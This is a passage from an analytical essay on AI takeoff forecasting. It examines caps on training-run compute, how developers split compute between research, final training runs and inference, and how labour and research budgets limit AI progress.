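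Davidson expected the largest run to have less room to increase its share of the world's compute by 2030. He guessed that spending on the run would grow about 400-fold, from PaLM's $10 million to $4 billion, while the world's total compute would grow about fivefold for reasons other than better chips. Better chips increase the run's compute and the total equally, so they don't change the run's share. That share would therefore grow 80-fold, or about two orders of magnitude, leaving room for one to two more orders of magnitude. The Full Takeoff Model uses a median of about one because it counts only separate GPUs.

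How fast a developer could use up this room is also a guess. In the main text, Davidson assumes that a run's share of compute grows at 110% a year after wake-up, or tenfold every two years. In his summary, he uses 75%, or tenfold every three years. He thinks the share could conceivably rise a hundredfold in one year if a large actor bought most of the output of Nvidia or of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips. He points out that developers could rule out such a jump by scaling up training early, while AI is still weak, so that no room remains later. He doesn't conclude that they should, partly because bigger runs might bring wake-up forward by many years.

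Developers did scale up early. Epoch AI estimated in July 2025 that the largest run so far, xAI's Grok 3, had used about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 200 times as much as PaLM. It also valued the AI training hardware in the US at about $99 billion. At the price-performance that Epoch AI uses for the H100, this hardware could perform about 7 × 10^28 FLOP in a year at full capacity, and a tenth of that would be 17 times the compute used to train Grok 3.

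Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Epoch AI assumes they achieve 40% of their theoretical speed, which reduces the multiple from 17 to about 7. Davidson also assumed perfect use of the world's chips, so by the same standard he overstated the room for growth in 2022 by 0.4 orders of magnitude. But the $99 billion leaves out chips in other countries and Google's own AI chips. If those doubled the stock, a run at Davidson's cap would be 14 times the size of Grok 3's at 40% of theoretical speed and 34 times at full speed.

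That is 1.1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, so by 2025 the room had shrunk to roughly what Davidson expected for 2030. It shrank even though the stock of chips also grew quickly. The AI hardware in the US alone could do more than three times as much computation in 2025 as Lohn estimated for all the world's separate GPUs in 2022, although the two estimates count chips slightly differently. Davidson's fastest scenario needs room for at least two orders of magnitude, so reassigning existing chips could no longer produce it if his 10% cap held.

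In dollars, there was far more room for growth. If renting chips for a year costs 40% of their purchase price, Grok 3's computation would have cost about $600 million, excluding electricity and staff. That is somewhat below the $1 billion that Cotra projected for 2025, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* likewise concludes that she and Davidson were close on willingness to spend. Cotra's cap of $300 billion is about 500 times higher than Grok 3's cost. Davidson's cap is only $4 billion, a tenth of a year's rent on $99 billion of hardware. Raising spending on a run from $4 billion to $300 billion would require many more chips, however much one developer was willing to pay.

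Updating these estimates to 2026 would require new figures for the compute and cost of the largest run since Grok 3, and for the number of AI chips now in use. The largest run and the stock of chips have almost certainly both grown, and how much room is left for a larger run depends on which grew faster.

### Whether one developer could use a tenth

Rival companies own the world's AI chips, and none of them has as much as 30%, if Epoch AI's figures are right. Epoch AI estimates that an organisation with all American AI compute would have four to five times as much as the largest project has now. The largest developer therefore has between a fifth and a quarter of the US total, and a smaller share of the world's.

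To use 10% of a year's American compute, this developer would have to put every chip it has on one run for about five or six months, leaving none for customers or experiments. If it used half its chips for four months, the run would take about 4% of the year's American compute. The developer could rent more chips from cloud providers, but it would have to compete with its rivals for them.

Long runs would let a developer reach a given share with fewer chips, but there is a cost to waiting. A developer that starts later can use better chips, better algorithms and a bigger budget. If it has to fix all of these at the start, a run of length L that ends at time T achieves effective compute proportional to

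$$L\, e^{g(T-L)}$$

where g is the growth rate of the effective compute available to the developer. This is largest when L = 1/g. Cotra's projections have spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each growing at about 28% a year, so g is 84% and the best length is 14 months. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that effective compute actually grew 10.7-fold a year, which makes g about 240% and the best length only five months. (The 10.7 includes a contribution from runs getting longer, so the optimum is probably a little longer than that.) A five-month run needs 24% of the world's chips to reach Davidson's cap. In practice developers can add new chips partway through, which weakens the limit.

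A quarter of the world's chips would also be hard to put in one place. Davidson thought that spreading training efficiently over so many chips would be a bigger engineering obstacle than in the past, and he didn't know how long it would take to overcome. Training over several sites makes it easier to supply power, but chips training the same model have to exchange results frequently, and links between distant sites are slower than links inside a building. Epoch AI assumed a single site in its national-project scenario because supplying power to one site is harder. The site would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but Epoch AI thought a determined government could supply it.

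That scenario would also exceed Davidson's cap. It pools nearly all American AI chips, the equivalent of 27 million H100s, for 100 days, which is 27% of what those chips could do in a year. Even if the US had only half of the world's AI compute, the run would use about 14% of the world's total for the year. Epoch AI calculates that the run could reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the compute used to train Grok 3. Pooling accounts for a factor of four or five, and most of the rest comes from buying more and better chips. The timetable is optimistic, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because developers usually test their methods at intermediate sizes first, and a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips.

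A national project has some official support. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that Apollo would be the better model because it involved the whole of society, while the Manhattan Project had a narrow focus. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues against expecting either, using the example of electricity: armies depend on it for every tank and missile, but private companies developed and spread it, and governments remained customers.

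The historical evidence is mixed and depends on what one compares AI with. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a dataset of 35 past American innovations, in which the government led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the past developments in AI. A training run that costs 1% of GDP would belong in both groups. Where the government did lead, it most often used consortia and private contracts, so it might be able to pool chips for one run without taking ownership of them. Ten per cent therefore seems high for a company acting alone, but a national project could exceed it.

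### Reinforcement learning and what counts as one run

All these estimates assume that a training run has a clear beginning and end. That was roughly true when most of a model's abilities came from pre-training, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text. Developers now also use a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts is the same kind of computation as inference, and it can take up much of the total.

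Reinforcement learning can take far more computation than the size of the model suggests. Davidson compares AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that learned to play the computer game StarCraft II, with OpenAI's early language model GPT-1. The two were similar in size, with 139 million and 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). AlphaStar took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, roughly 20,000 times the 10^19 or so that GPT-1 took. Davidson attributes part of the gap to AlphaStar's longer tasks, its noisier training data and the use of many versions of the system playing each other.

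Regulators who set thresholds for training compute need a rule for which computation to count. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They warn that models increasingly learn from data generated by other models, and that developers update models so often that it is hard to tell a new model from a modified one.

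Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, then improves it with three rounds of reinforcement learning of 10^26 FLOP each, releasing a version after every round. The largest single run is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but training the final version took 6 × 10^26 in total. If another model used 2 × 10^26 FLOP to write some of the training data, the total could be 8 × 10^26. The largest of these figures is 2.7 times the smallest, a difference of 0.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a large part of the room for growth that remained in 2025.

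Reinforcement learning also loosens the practical limits on a run. Separate sites can produce attempts at tasks without exchanging results at every step, so the distance between them matters less than in pre-training. A developer can add new chips between rounds, which makes long runs more practical. The rounds may add up to more than 10% of a year's compute, even though the developer never uses more than a few per cent of the world's chips at once.

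Online learning would make the cap even harder to apply. If one model served customers on 30% of the world's chips and learned from everything it did there, its training would use 30% of the world's compute for as long as the service ran, even though nobody had reserved any chips for training.

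## Dividing computing power between research and use

Before developers train a model for release, they run experiments to find out which ideas work, generate synthetic data (training material written by other models) and train models that they never release. They also need chips to serve customers. A cap on one training run leaves all of this out, so it understates how much compute AI development uses.

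The compute used for a model's final training run can fall while the total used to develop the model rises. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more to develop the model as a whole. OpenAI was on course to increase its annual spending on research compute from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

### What developers spend it on

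The $5 billion comes from a breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending that Epoch AI published in 2025. The breakdown relies on press reports about documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. The reports listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years", and Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, for a total of $2 billion. It then combined research and training into one $5 billion figure, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates them. On these figures, research and development (R&D) took 74% of OpenAI's compute spending and inference 26%. The inference figure probably leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

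Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs for models OpenAI released or announced from about April 2024 to March 2025 cost about $480 million, less than a tenth of the company's spending on R&D compute. GPT-4.5 accounted for most of this. Epoch AI assumed that its training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric means of these ranges (about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12) give a cost of about $390 million. Even if all three values were at the top of their ranges, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, under a quarter of spending on R&D compute.

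Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) compared the two companies with OpenAI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Final runs | Final runs as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | about $480 million | 9.6% |
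| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each final run by dividing its estimated FLOP by the FLOP a chip performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rental price. A run of 10^25 FLOP on H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, would take about 11 million chip-hours if the chips reached 25% of their theoretical speed. At $2 an hour, that costs about $22 million. Using the ends of the ranges that Denain and Wu consider likely, the cost could be as low as $12 million or as high as $56 million. They ran 50,000 simulations to account for this uncertainty. For reinforcement learning, they give two ranges of chip utilisation, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The lower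 range would make final runs more expensive.

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This figure is somewhat too low because MiniMax's R&D total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Z.ai's total covers only the compute it rented, which makes its share look too high.

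Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can copy what works. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but they make it unlikely that OpenAI was an outlier.

All these figures are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix them. If experiments used chips half as efficiently as final runs, final runs with 10% of the spending would perform about 18% of the calculations.

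Anthropic's accounts can now be compared with these estimates. The company published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, while OpenAI postponed its own listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Anthropic doesn't explain how it divides its chips among uses, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates the split from the company's cost categories.

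| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

The total is the company's own figure, though half-year accounts in a prospectus are usually unaudited. Figures for all of 2025 fall in between. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* reports infrastructure spending of $7.3 billion, based on leaked accounts. Epoch AI cites a press report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training, which would be 56% of that spending.

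These proportions would make it hard for a developer to reach Davidson's cap of 10% of the world's compute on one run. If the final run uses a tenth of the developer's R&D compute, then for a run at the cap, the R&D would use all the world's chips. At MiniMax's proportion, it would still use 44% of them. To reach the cap, a developer would have to put a much larger share of its R&D compute into the final run than OpenAI did in 2024.

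### The best split in theory

Developers can often trade training compute for inference compute. A small model trained on more data can match a larger one and costs less to run, while a weaker model can match a stronger one by reasoning for longer before it answers. Suppose that performance depends on

$$T^{a}\, i^{b}$$

where T is spending on training and i is spending on inference per task. If the developer expects N tasks over the model's life, it pays T + Ni in total. Spending 1% more on training costs 0.01T. It allows the developer to cut i by a/b per cent with no loss of performance, which saves 0.01(a/b)Ni. The total is lowest when the cost equals the saving:

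$$\frac{T}{N i} = \frac{a}{b}$$

If a and b are equal, so that ten times as much training makes up for cutting inference to a tenth, the developer should spend the same on both.

Suppose a developer expects its model to perform a billion tasks, and can get the performance it wants by spending $1 billion on training and $1 per task on inference, for a total of $2 billion. With only $100 million of training, it would need $10 of inference per task, and with $10 billion of training it would need 10 cents. The total would be $10.1 billion in either case. If the developer expected 100 billion tasks instead, the cheapest choice would be to spend $10 billion on training and 10 cents per task, which also adds up to $10 billion. In this example, more tasks justify more spending on training, but training remains half of the total.

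The best split depends on how much inference extra training saves. If using ten times as much computing power for training cut the amount needed for inference by only two-thirds, training should get about a third of the money. The trade-off also works only within limits, because a very small model can't learn everything a large one can, and extra reasoning eventually stops helping. A developer that reaches one of these limits must accept an unequal split. Developers may also misjudge how many tasks a model will perform before a better one replaces it. When chips are scarce, the number of tasks isn't fixed, because the developer decides how many customers to turn away.

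OpenAI's spending in 2024 doesn't match an equal split. Inference cost nearly four times as much as the final runs, and R&D as a whole cost nearly three times as much as inference. The formula covers the training of one model, not the experiments that precede it, which involve a second trade-off. If E is spending on experiments, F is spending on the final run, and algorithmic efficiency rises with E to the power r, then effective compute is proportional to

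$$F E^{r}$$

By the same reasoning, the best ratio of experiment compute (E) to final-run compute (F) is r. With GATE's returns to software research, r is 1.25, so experiments should get 56% of R&D compute and the final run 44%. To justify OpenAI's 9.6% share for the final run, r would have to be about 9.4, meaning that doubling experiment compute would make algorithms nearly 700 times as efficient.

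Such returns are implausible. A likelier explanation is that what a developer learns from experiments also improves its later models, whereas a final training run yields a single model that soon becomes obsolete. The R&D total also includes synthetic data and unreleased models, which shouldn't be counted in E.

Growth may explain why R&D as a whole gets more computing power than inference, because developers do research now to serve customers later. If research spending should match the inference bill a year later, and that bill triples every year, research should cost three times as much as current inference, or 75% of the total. This is close to OpenAI's 74% in 2024, and Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at threefold a year. Anthropic fits less well, since the $1.2 billion it spent on research and internal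 use in the first half of 2025 was only about half of what it spent on serving customers a year later. Still, if the explanation is even partly right, research will lose some of its share when growth slows.

### How high research's share could go

A developer with no customers can spend all its compute on research as long as someone else pays. The maximum share is lower for a developer that relies on its own revenue, and Anthropic's accounts can be used to estimate it. In the first half of 2026, serving customers cost Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. After subtracting that, partner fees and marketing, 66 cents were left. If Anthropic had spent all 66 cents on research compute and nothing on salaries, research would have made up 81% of its compute spending.

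The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives 2%, because serving customers then cost 88 cents per dollar of revenue. Yet research and internal use took at least 51%, with investors funding the difference. The limit therefore depends mostly on profit margins and investors' willingness to fund losses. If competition forced Anthropic to cut prices until serving customers cost 50 cents per dollar of revenue, and its partners and marketing took the same share of revenue as before, its limit would fall to about 38%.

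Revenue growth is the main reason to expect research's share of computing power to fall. The blog post *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* notes that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, while AI companies' compute has grown about threefold. To keep this up, companies have to earn more from each unit of compute that serves customers, or devote a larger share of their compute to customers. The post includes a guess that inference now takes about half of OpenAI's compute, if not more.

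OpenAI's figures for 2025 suggest something similar. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies that the 2025 budget was about $17 billion. R&D compute for 2025 was projected at $9 billion, which would be 54% of that budget, down from 74% the year before, but the true share could be quite different. The $17 billion total looks about right, though. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which were leaked to the press, show costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

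At Anthropic, however, research took a growing share of computing power while revenue rose fourteenfold. Each dollar Anthropic spent on serving customers brought in $6.80 in the first half of 2026, compared with $1.14 a year earlier, so it could sell far more without using a larger share of its chips to serve them. Anthropic says it doesn't have enough compute to meet demand, according to Tom's Hardware, so every chip it reserves for research reduces its sales. An extra chip would earn less than the average, but Anthropic is giving up enough sales that it must expect a lot from its research.

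The blog post also gives a reason for developers to resist a fall in the share of compute spent on research. A company that spends most of its compute on inference is in effect admitting that better models are no longer worth the investment, and without that investment it would be little more than a cloud provider.

AI systems that do research are the main reason to expect research's share of computing power to rise. They use compute for inference, and testing each idea they propose takes more. Anthropic appears to count this inference, along with other internal use, as R&D in its accounts, so replacing human researchers with AI would raise the R&D share even if training stayed the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making the use of AI to build better AI the core of the business plan. He writes that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if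 it fails to do this.

OpenAI's researchers are already using much more inference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that their spending on coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, was doubling roughly every month. That can't last long, because at that rate an item that starts at 0.1% of a fixed research budget would use up the whole budget in ten months. Either the spending is still tiny or its growth will soon slow, but the growth rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

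A leading developer could plausibly use between half and four-fifths of its compute for research over the next few years. The lower end is near the 2025 estimates for both companies, and the upper end is near Anthropic's limit at its 2026 margins. Heavy outside funding could raise the share above this range, and a price war could lower it below half.

Research takes a much smaller share of the world's AI compute than of frontier developers' own compute. Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably doesn't go to these developers. If they had half of it and used three-quarters of that for research, their research would take 38% of the world's AI compute. At OpenAI's 2024 proportions, all their final training runs together would take less than 4%. Other companies and universities also do research, but applying Anthropic's two-thirds to all the world's chips would still greatly overstate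 the total.

### What the models assume

In the Full Takeoff Model, the 10% cap applies only to the largest training run. Research as a whole uses more compute than that run because AI also does some of the research. But AI's abilities depend on the largest run, and therefore on how much of a developer's compute goes into it. If a developer had a quarter of the world's compute and divided it as OpenAI did in 2024, less than 2% of the world's total would go into final training runs.

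GATE models the computing power used for training and inference, but not for research experiments. Its planner spends money on software research separately from chips, and its equation for software progress has no term for experiments. Greenblatt noted this gap in a review published by Epoch AI, adding that he thought research was using more compute than either training or useful inference. Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's compute spending support his view, with about $4.5 billion for research other than final training runs, $1.8 billion for inference and $0.5 billion for final training runs.

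The omission makes software research too easy to expand. The planner pays a steep premium for adding chips quickly, but not for increasing research spending quickly. If most of a research budget has to go on chips, rapid expansion should make research more expensive too. Experiments would also compete with training and customers for existing chips, so faster software progress would leave less compute for deploying AI. GATE includes diminishing returns to research, which make rapid expansion less worthwhile, but its research still takes no chips away from other uses.

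The AI Futures model, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in December 2025, comes closer to what Greenblatt asked for. It treats experiment compute as a separate input to software progress and accounts for the compute that runs AI coders. Its developers set the division based on how they expect AI companies to behave, rather than calculating the best one.

It isn't obvious what the "best" division of computing power between experiments and training should mean. A company that wanted the most capable model on 31 December should use every chip for experiments until a certain date, then every chip for training. Real companies have no such deadline. They keep releasing models, and they run experiments for the next one while training the current one.

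A weaker test is still possible. If a company divides its research compute well, moving one chip from running AI coders to running experiments shouldn't change the speed of software progress. If progress speeds up, experiments were getting too little compute, and if it slows down, they were getting too much. One of the model's developers suspected that the assumed division would fail this test. If so, software progress in the model is slower than its chips would allow, and a company that divided the same chips better would progress faster than the forecast.

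## The share of labour and research budgets

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* also caps annual spending on research into better chips at 3% of GWP, or about $2.5 trillion. The semiconductor industry was spending about $70 billion a year on research when he wrote it, so the cap allows a 35-fold increase.

### Where the 3% comes from

Davidson starts from the industry's revenue of about $550 billion, which he says is six times its research spending. He expects revenue to grow towards $30 trillion, which would put research spending at $5 trillion at the same ratio. He halves that to $2.5 trillion because the world spends only about $2 trillion on all research.

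Two of these numbers are wrong. Dividing $550 billion by $70 billion gives nearly 8, not 6. The $30 trillion is based on Davidson's older 30% cap on compute, and under the current 10% cap it would be about $10 trillion.

| Inputs | Chip revenue | Revenue per dollar of research | Research spending | After halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's | $30 trillion | 6 | $5.0 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
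| With the ratio corrected | $30 trillion | 7.9 | $3.8 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
| With the ratio corrected and a 10% cap on compute | $10 trillion | 7.9 | $1.3 trillion | $0.6 trillion |

With both corrections, spending on chip research would reach about 1.3% of GWP, or $1.3 trillion, which is 18 times the $70 billion. That is already less than the world spends on research, so there would be no reason to halve it. Davidson's method, applied to his current numbers, therefore gives less than half of his cap.

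The halving made little difference anyway, because $2.5 trillion is still a quarter more than the cost of all research worldwide. If research in other fields carried on as before, total research spending would be about $4.4 trillion, or 5% of the $85 trillion GWP that Davidson uses, compared with a little over 2% when he wrote.

The ratio of revenue to research probably wouldn't stay constant either. Davidson argues that anyone about to spend $1 trillion on compute for a training run should be willing to pay $500 billion for research that doubles FLOP per dollar. His own estimates imply that this research would cost only about $170 billion. Each doubling of cumulative research has recently produced 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar, so a single doubling takes about 14% more cumulative research. Cumulative research is growing at about 6% a year, and annual spending is $70 billion, so the total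 is about $1.2 trillion, and 14% of that is about $170 billion. At that price, buyers of compute would want much more chip research than they get now, and the industry might spend a larger share of its revenue on it. A cap of 3% could then be reasonable after all, though not for the reason Davidson gives.

The room for growth under the cap also depends on what counts as chip research. The Full Takeoff Model uses the figure for the whole semiconductor industry, about $80 billion in 2022. Davidson also considers a wider category, computing and electronics, at about $400 billion, and a narrower one, research on chips for AI, at perhaps a few billion. Spending in the wider category could grow only about sixfold before reaching $2.5 trillion, while spending in the narrower one could grow about 600-fold from $4 billion. He thinks the narrower category matters more in the near term, while designers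 can still adapt existing manufacturing methods to AI, and the wider one matters more later, when progress may depend on entirely new kinds of computing. He therefore suspects that the model underestimates chip progress at first and overestimates it later.

Davidson gives a growth rate for software research but no ceiling. He is unsure how much the world was spending on it, guessing $10–100 billion in one place and $10–20 billion in another. If software research had the same ceiling of $2.5 trillion, spending could grow at least 25-fold and perhaps 250-fold.

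The model also divides labour, capital and compute between production and the two kinds of research, according to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. Davidson's chapter on investment doesn't give a maximum fraction for each, and the public code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, reads its parameters from a separate spreadsheet. The labour caps of 0.1% and 1% used below are therefore illustrative round numbers, not values from the model.

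### Labour caps in numbers of people

The world has about 3.6 billion workers, so a cap of 0.1% would allow 3.6 million researchers and a cap of 1% would allow 36 million. Davidson guesses that about 20,000 high-quality researchers were working on AI software. He multiplied DeepMind's staff of about 1,000 by 20, assuming the whole field was that much larger. His guess predates most of the recent boom, so the number today is almost certainly higher.

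Research budgets give a rough idea of the other groups. The table assumes that a researcher costs $200,000 a year, including equipment and support.

| Group | People | Share of the world's workers |
|---|---|---|
| AI software researchers, Davidson's guess | 20,000 | 0.0006% |
| Chip researchers, from $70 billion a year | 350,000 | 0.01% |
| Labour cap of 0.1% | 3.6 million | 0.1% |
| All researchers, from $2 trillion a year | 10 million | 0.3% |
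| Chip researchers at Davidson's 3% cap | 12.5 million | 0.3% |
| Labour cap of 1% | 36 million | 1% |

The $200,000 figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and it's probably too low for AI. DeepMind was spending about $1 billion a year, or $1 million per employee. At that rate, $2.5 trillion would pay for only 2.5 million people.

Even the number of AI researchers depends on who counts as one. Davidson cites 80,000 AI journal publications and just 200 new AI PhDs in 2020. The number of publications suggests that far more than 20,000 people do some AI research. The PhD figure may be so low because few of them trained specifically for it, or because the count covers only some universities.

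Both labour caps are so far above 20,000 that they would have little effect for a long time. If the number of AI researchers grew at 25% a year, the rate Davidson expects for software research spending after wake-up, it would reach 0.1% of the workforce in 21 years and 1% in 30. The 1% cap is also more than three times the estimated number of researchers in all fields, so reaching it would mean employing tens of millions of people who don't do research now. The supply of people who can do the work would probably limit AI research long before any cap in this range did.

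### How quickly a field can absorb people

Davidson looked for cases where research spending had grown quickly. The figures below are his, adjusted for inflation, with the total increase worked out from the growth rate.

| Research spending | Period | Growth a year | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| US space research | 1954–66 | 36% | 75-fold |
| US civilian research | 1950–66 | 17% | 15-fold |
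| US defence research | 1950–62 | 15% | 6-fold |
| Nvidia | 2016–21 | 19% | 2.6-fold |
| ASML, which makes chip-making machines | 2016–21 | 17% | 2.3-fold |

Only space research grew more than 35-fold, the most that Davidson's cap allows, and it started from a small base, whereas chip research would start from $70 billion.

These figures also overstate how quickly the number of researchers grew if salaries rose faster than inflation, as they tend to when employers compete for scarce specialists. If a government suddenly tripled the budget for chip research, it might get hardly any more research in the first year, because the same people would be earning more. Davidson worries that his model is too cautious because it assumes research spending grows steadily after wake-up, with no initial jump. But if few suitable people were available to hire, most of the money in such a jump would go on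 higher pay.

A single company can grow faster than its field by hiring from rivals, which is one reason Davidson hesitates to generalise from the chip manufacturer TSMC. The world as a whole has to train people or attract them from other work. Suppose each experienced researcher can train one newcomer at a time and training takes three years. The field can then double every three years, a growth rate of 23% a year. Davidson expects similar growth in research spending, 17% a year for chips and 25% for software, though he didn't derive his rates this way.

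People who already have related skills need less training. Davidson thinks that enough capable people work in finance, physics and materials science for chip research to double every three or four years. The response to covid-19 made him more optimistic about scientists' willingness to change fields. The number of papers about the disease rose almost a hundredfold between January and June 2020. But he doubts that the new authors contributed nearly as much as the existing experts, and the field barely existed in January, so fast growth was almost inevitable.

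AI research has also expanded fast. Davidson uses data from a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu, who estimated the number of researchers in three areas of machine learning by counting authors on papers. Between 2012 and 2020, after adjustments for pay and inflation, research inputs grew at 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in research on graphs (networks of connected items). At those rates, they grew fivefold, 18-fold and 29-fold in eight years.

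Davidson thinks the real growth was lower. The number of authors doesn't closely track the number of full-time researchers, and many of the newcomers were probably young. Besiroglu adjusted for quality using scientists' average pay in each country, which wouldn't account for a new student contributing less than an experienced colleague in the same country.

Later entrants needn't be worse, though. Many very able people chose other careers when AI was obscure and paid less, and they may be better at it than some who joined early, so quality needn't fall as it would if the ablest had joined first. It is most likely to fall when a field grows too quickly for employers to select and train people properly.

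### Ten times the researchers, less than ten times the progress

Even equally good researchers get in each other's way. Two teams may make the same discovery, and people in a large field spend more time keeping up with each other's work. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) includes it in a formula that also takes account of computing power. For a given state of algorithms, the speed of progress is proportional to

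$$F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

where L is research labour, K is the compute available for experiments, and F combines the two into one measure of research effort. The exponent λ has the same role as in GATE: when it is 0.7, doubling effort makes progress only 1.6 times as fast.

Suppose the number of AI researchers rises from 20,000 to 200,000 and the newcomers are half as productive as the existing researchers. The total is then equivalent to 110,000 of the original researchers, or 5.5 times as many as before. If λ is 0.7, and we ignore compute for now, progress becomes 3.3 times as fast.

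Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. A common form for F, of the same kind as the earlier formula for output from cognitive labour and everything else, is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2} L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where K and L both start at 1. The more negative ρ is, the harder it is to substitute labour for compute. The last two rows of the table use a value of −0.2.

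| Assumptions, each added to those above it | Speed of progress (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the researchers | 10 |
| Newcomers are half as productive | 5.5 |
| λ is 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Research needs compute, which rises tenfold | 4.0 |
| Compute stays the same instead | 1.7 |

The fourth row is higher than the third because compute has risen tenfold while effective labour has risen only 5.5-fold. All the values are illustrative, but none is extreme. With these values, a tenfold increase in staff raises speed by only 70%, and much of the shortfall comes from the lack of extra compute. A cap on labour or research budgets is therefore of little use for predicting the pace of progress without an assumption about compute for experiments.

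The exponent λ still sets no limit on how fast progress can go if enough researchers are added. With λ at 0.7 and compute keeping pace, a thousandfold increase in equally good researchers would make progress 126 times as fast. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that unlimited speed is unrealistic, using the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of extra engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over, and each step has to wait for the one before.

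If such steps take up a fifth of a project, even an unlimited number of people can't finish it more than five times as fast. Ten times as many people would finish it 3.6 times as fast, assuming they could divide the rest perfectly. Epoch AI adds that this isn't a fixed physical limit. If developed, an accurate simulation of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once, and better robots could rebuild the factory more quickly.

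Davidson leaves λ out of his main calculations for simplicity. He argues that including it would make little difference to whether AI could keep accelerating its own research, because any estimate has to fit the historical data. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If research inputs have grown at 20% a year and algorithmic efficiency at 25%, then r times λ must be 1.25. For example, r could be 1.25 and λ could be 1, or r could be 2.5 and λ could be 0.5. Both pairs give the same forecast if research inputs keep growing at 20%.

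The two pairs give different forecasts for a sudden expansion. If research inputs rise tenfold at once, progress speeds up tenfold when λ is 1 but only about threefold when λ is 0.5. Davidson acknowledges that a larger stepping-on-toes effect means a longer delay before faster-growing inputs produce faster-growing results. The effect therefore matters most when research spending rises much faster than before, as it does in the scenarios for which forecasters use caps.

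Progress also gets harder as it accumulates. Davidson's central estimate of r for software is 1.25, which means each doubling of efficiency takes 74% more research than the one before. For chips, with r at 5.2, each doubling takes only 14% more. A ceiling on software research would therefore slow progress more than a similar ceiling on chip research.

### AI systems as research labour

AI systems could also supply research labour. Davidson's 3% cap covers people and equipment but excludes the value of AI systems that do chip research, which he models separately. As AI takes over more of the work, the cap applies to a smaller share of the total effort, and AI labour is limited instead by how much compute developers assign to it.

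The gain from partial automation is modest at first. If AI does a quarter of research tasks, people can move to the other three-quarters, which then get a third more labour. That is only slightly more than one year of growth at 25% would add. Davidson estimates that automation starts to matter as much as rising human investment when AI does about 25% of tasks, or somewhat later if the remaining tasks slow down the rest. At 90%, the remaining tasks would get ten times as much human labour, and research effort could rise tenfold if AI also did ten times as much work on the tasks it had taken over.

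Davidson also works through an example of full automation:

1. If 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of algorithms every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years.
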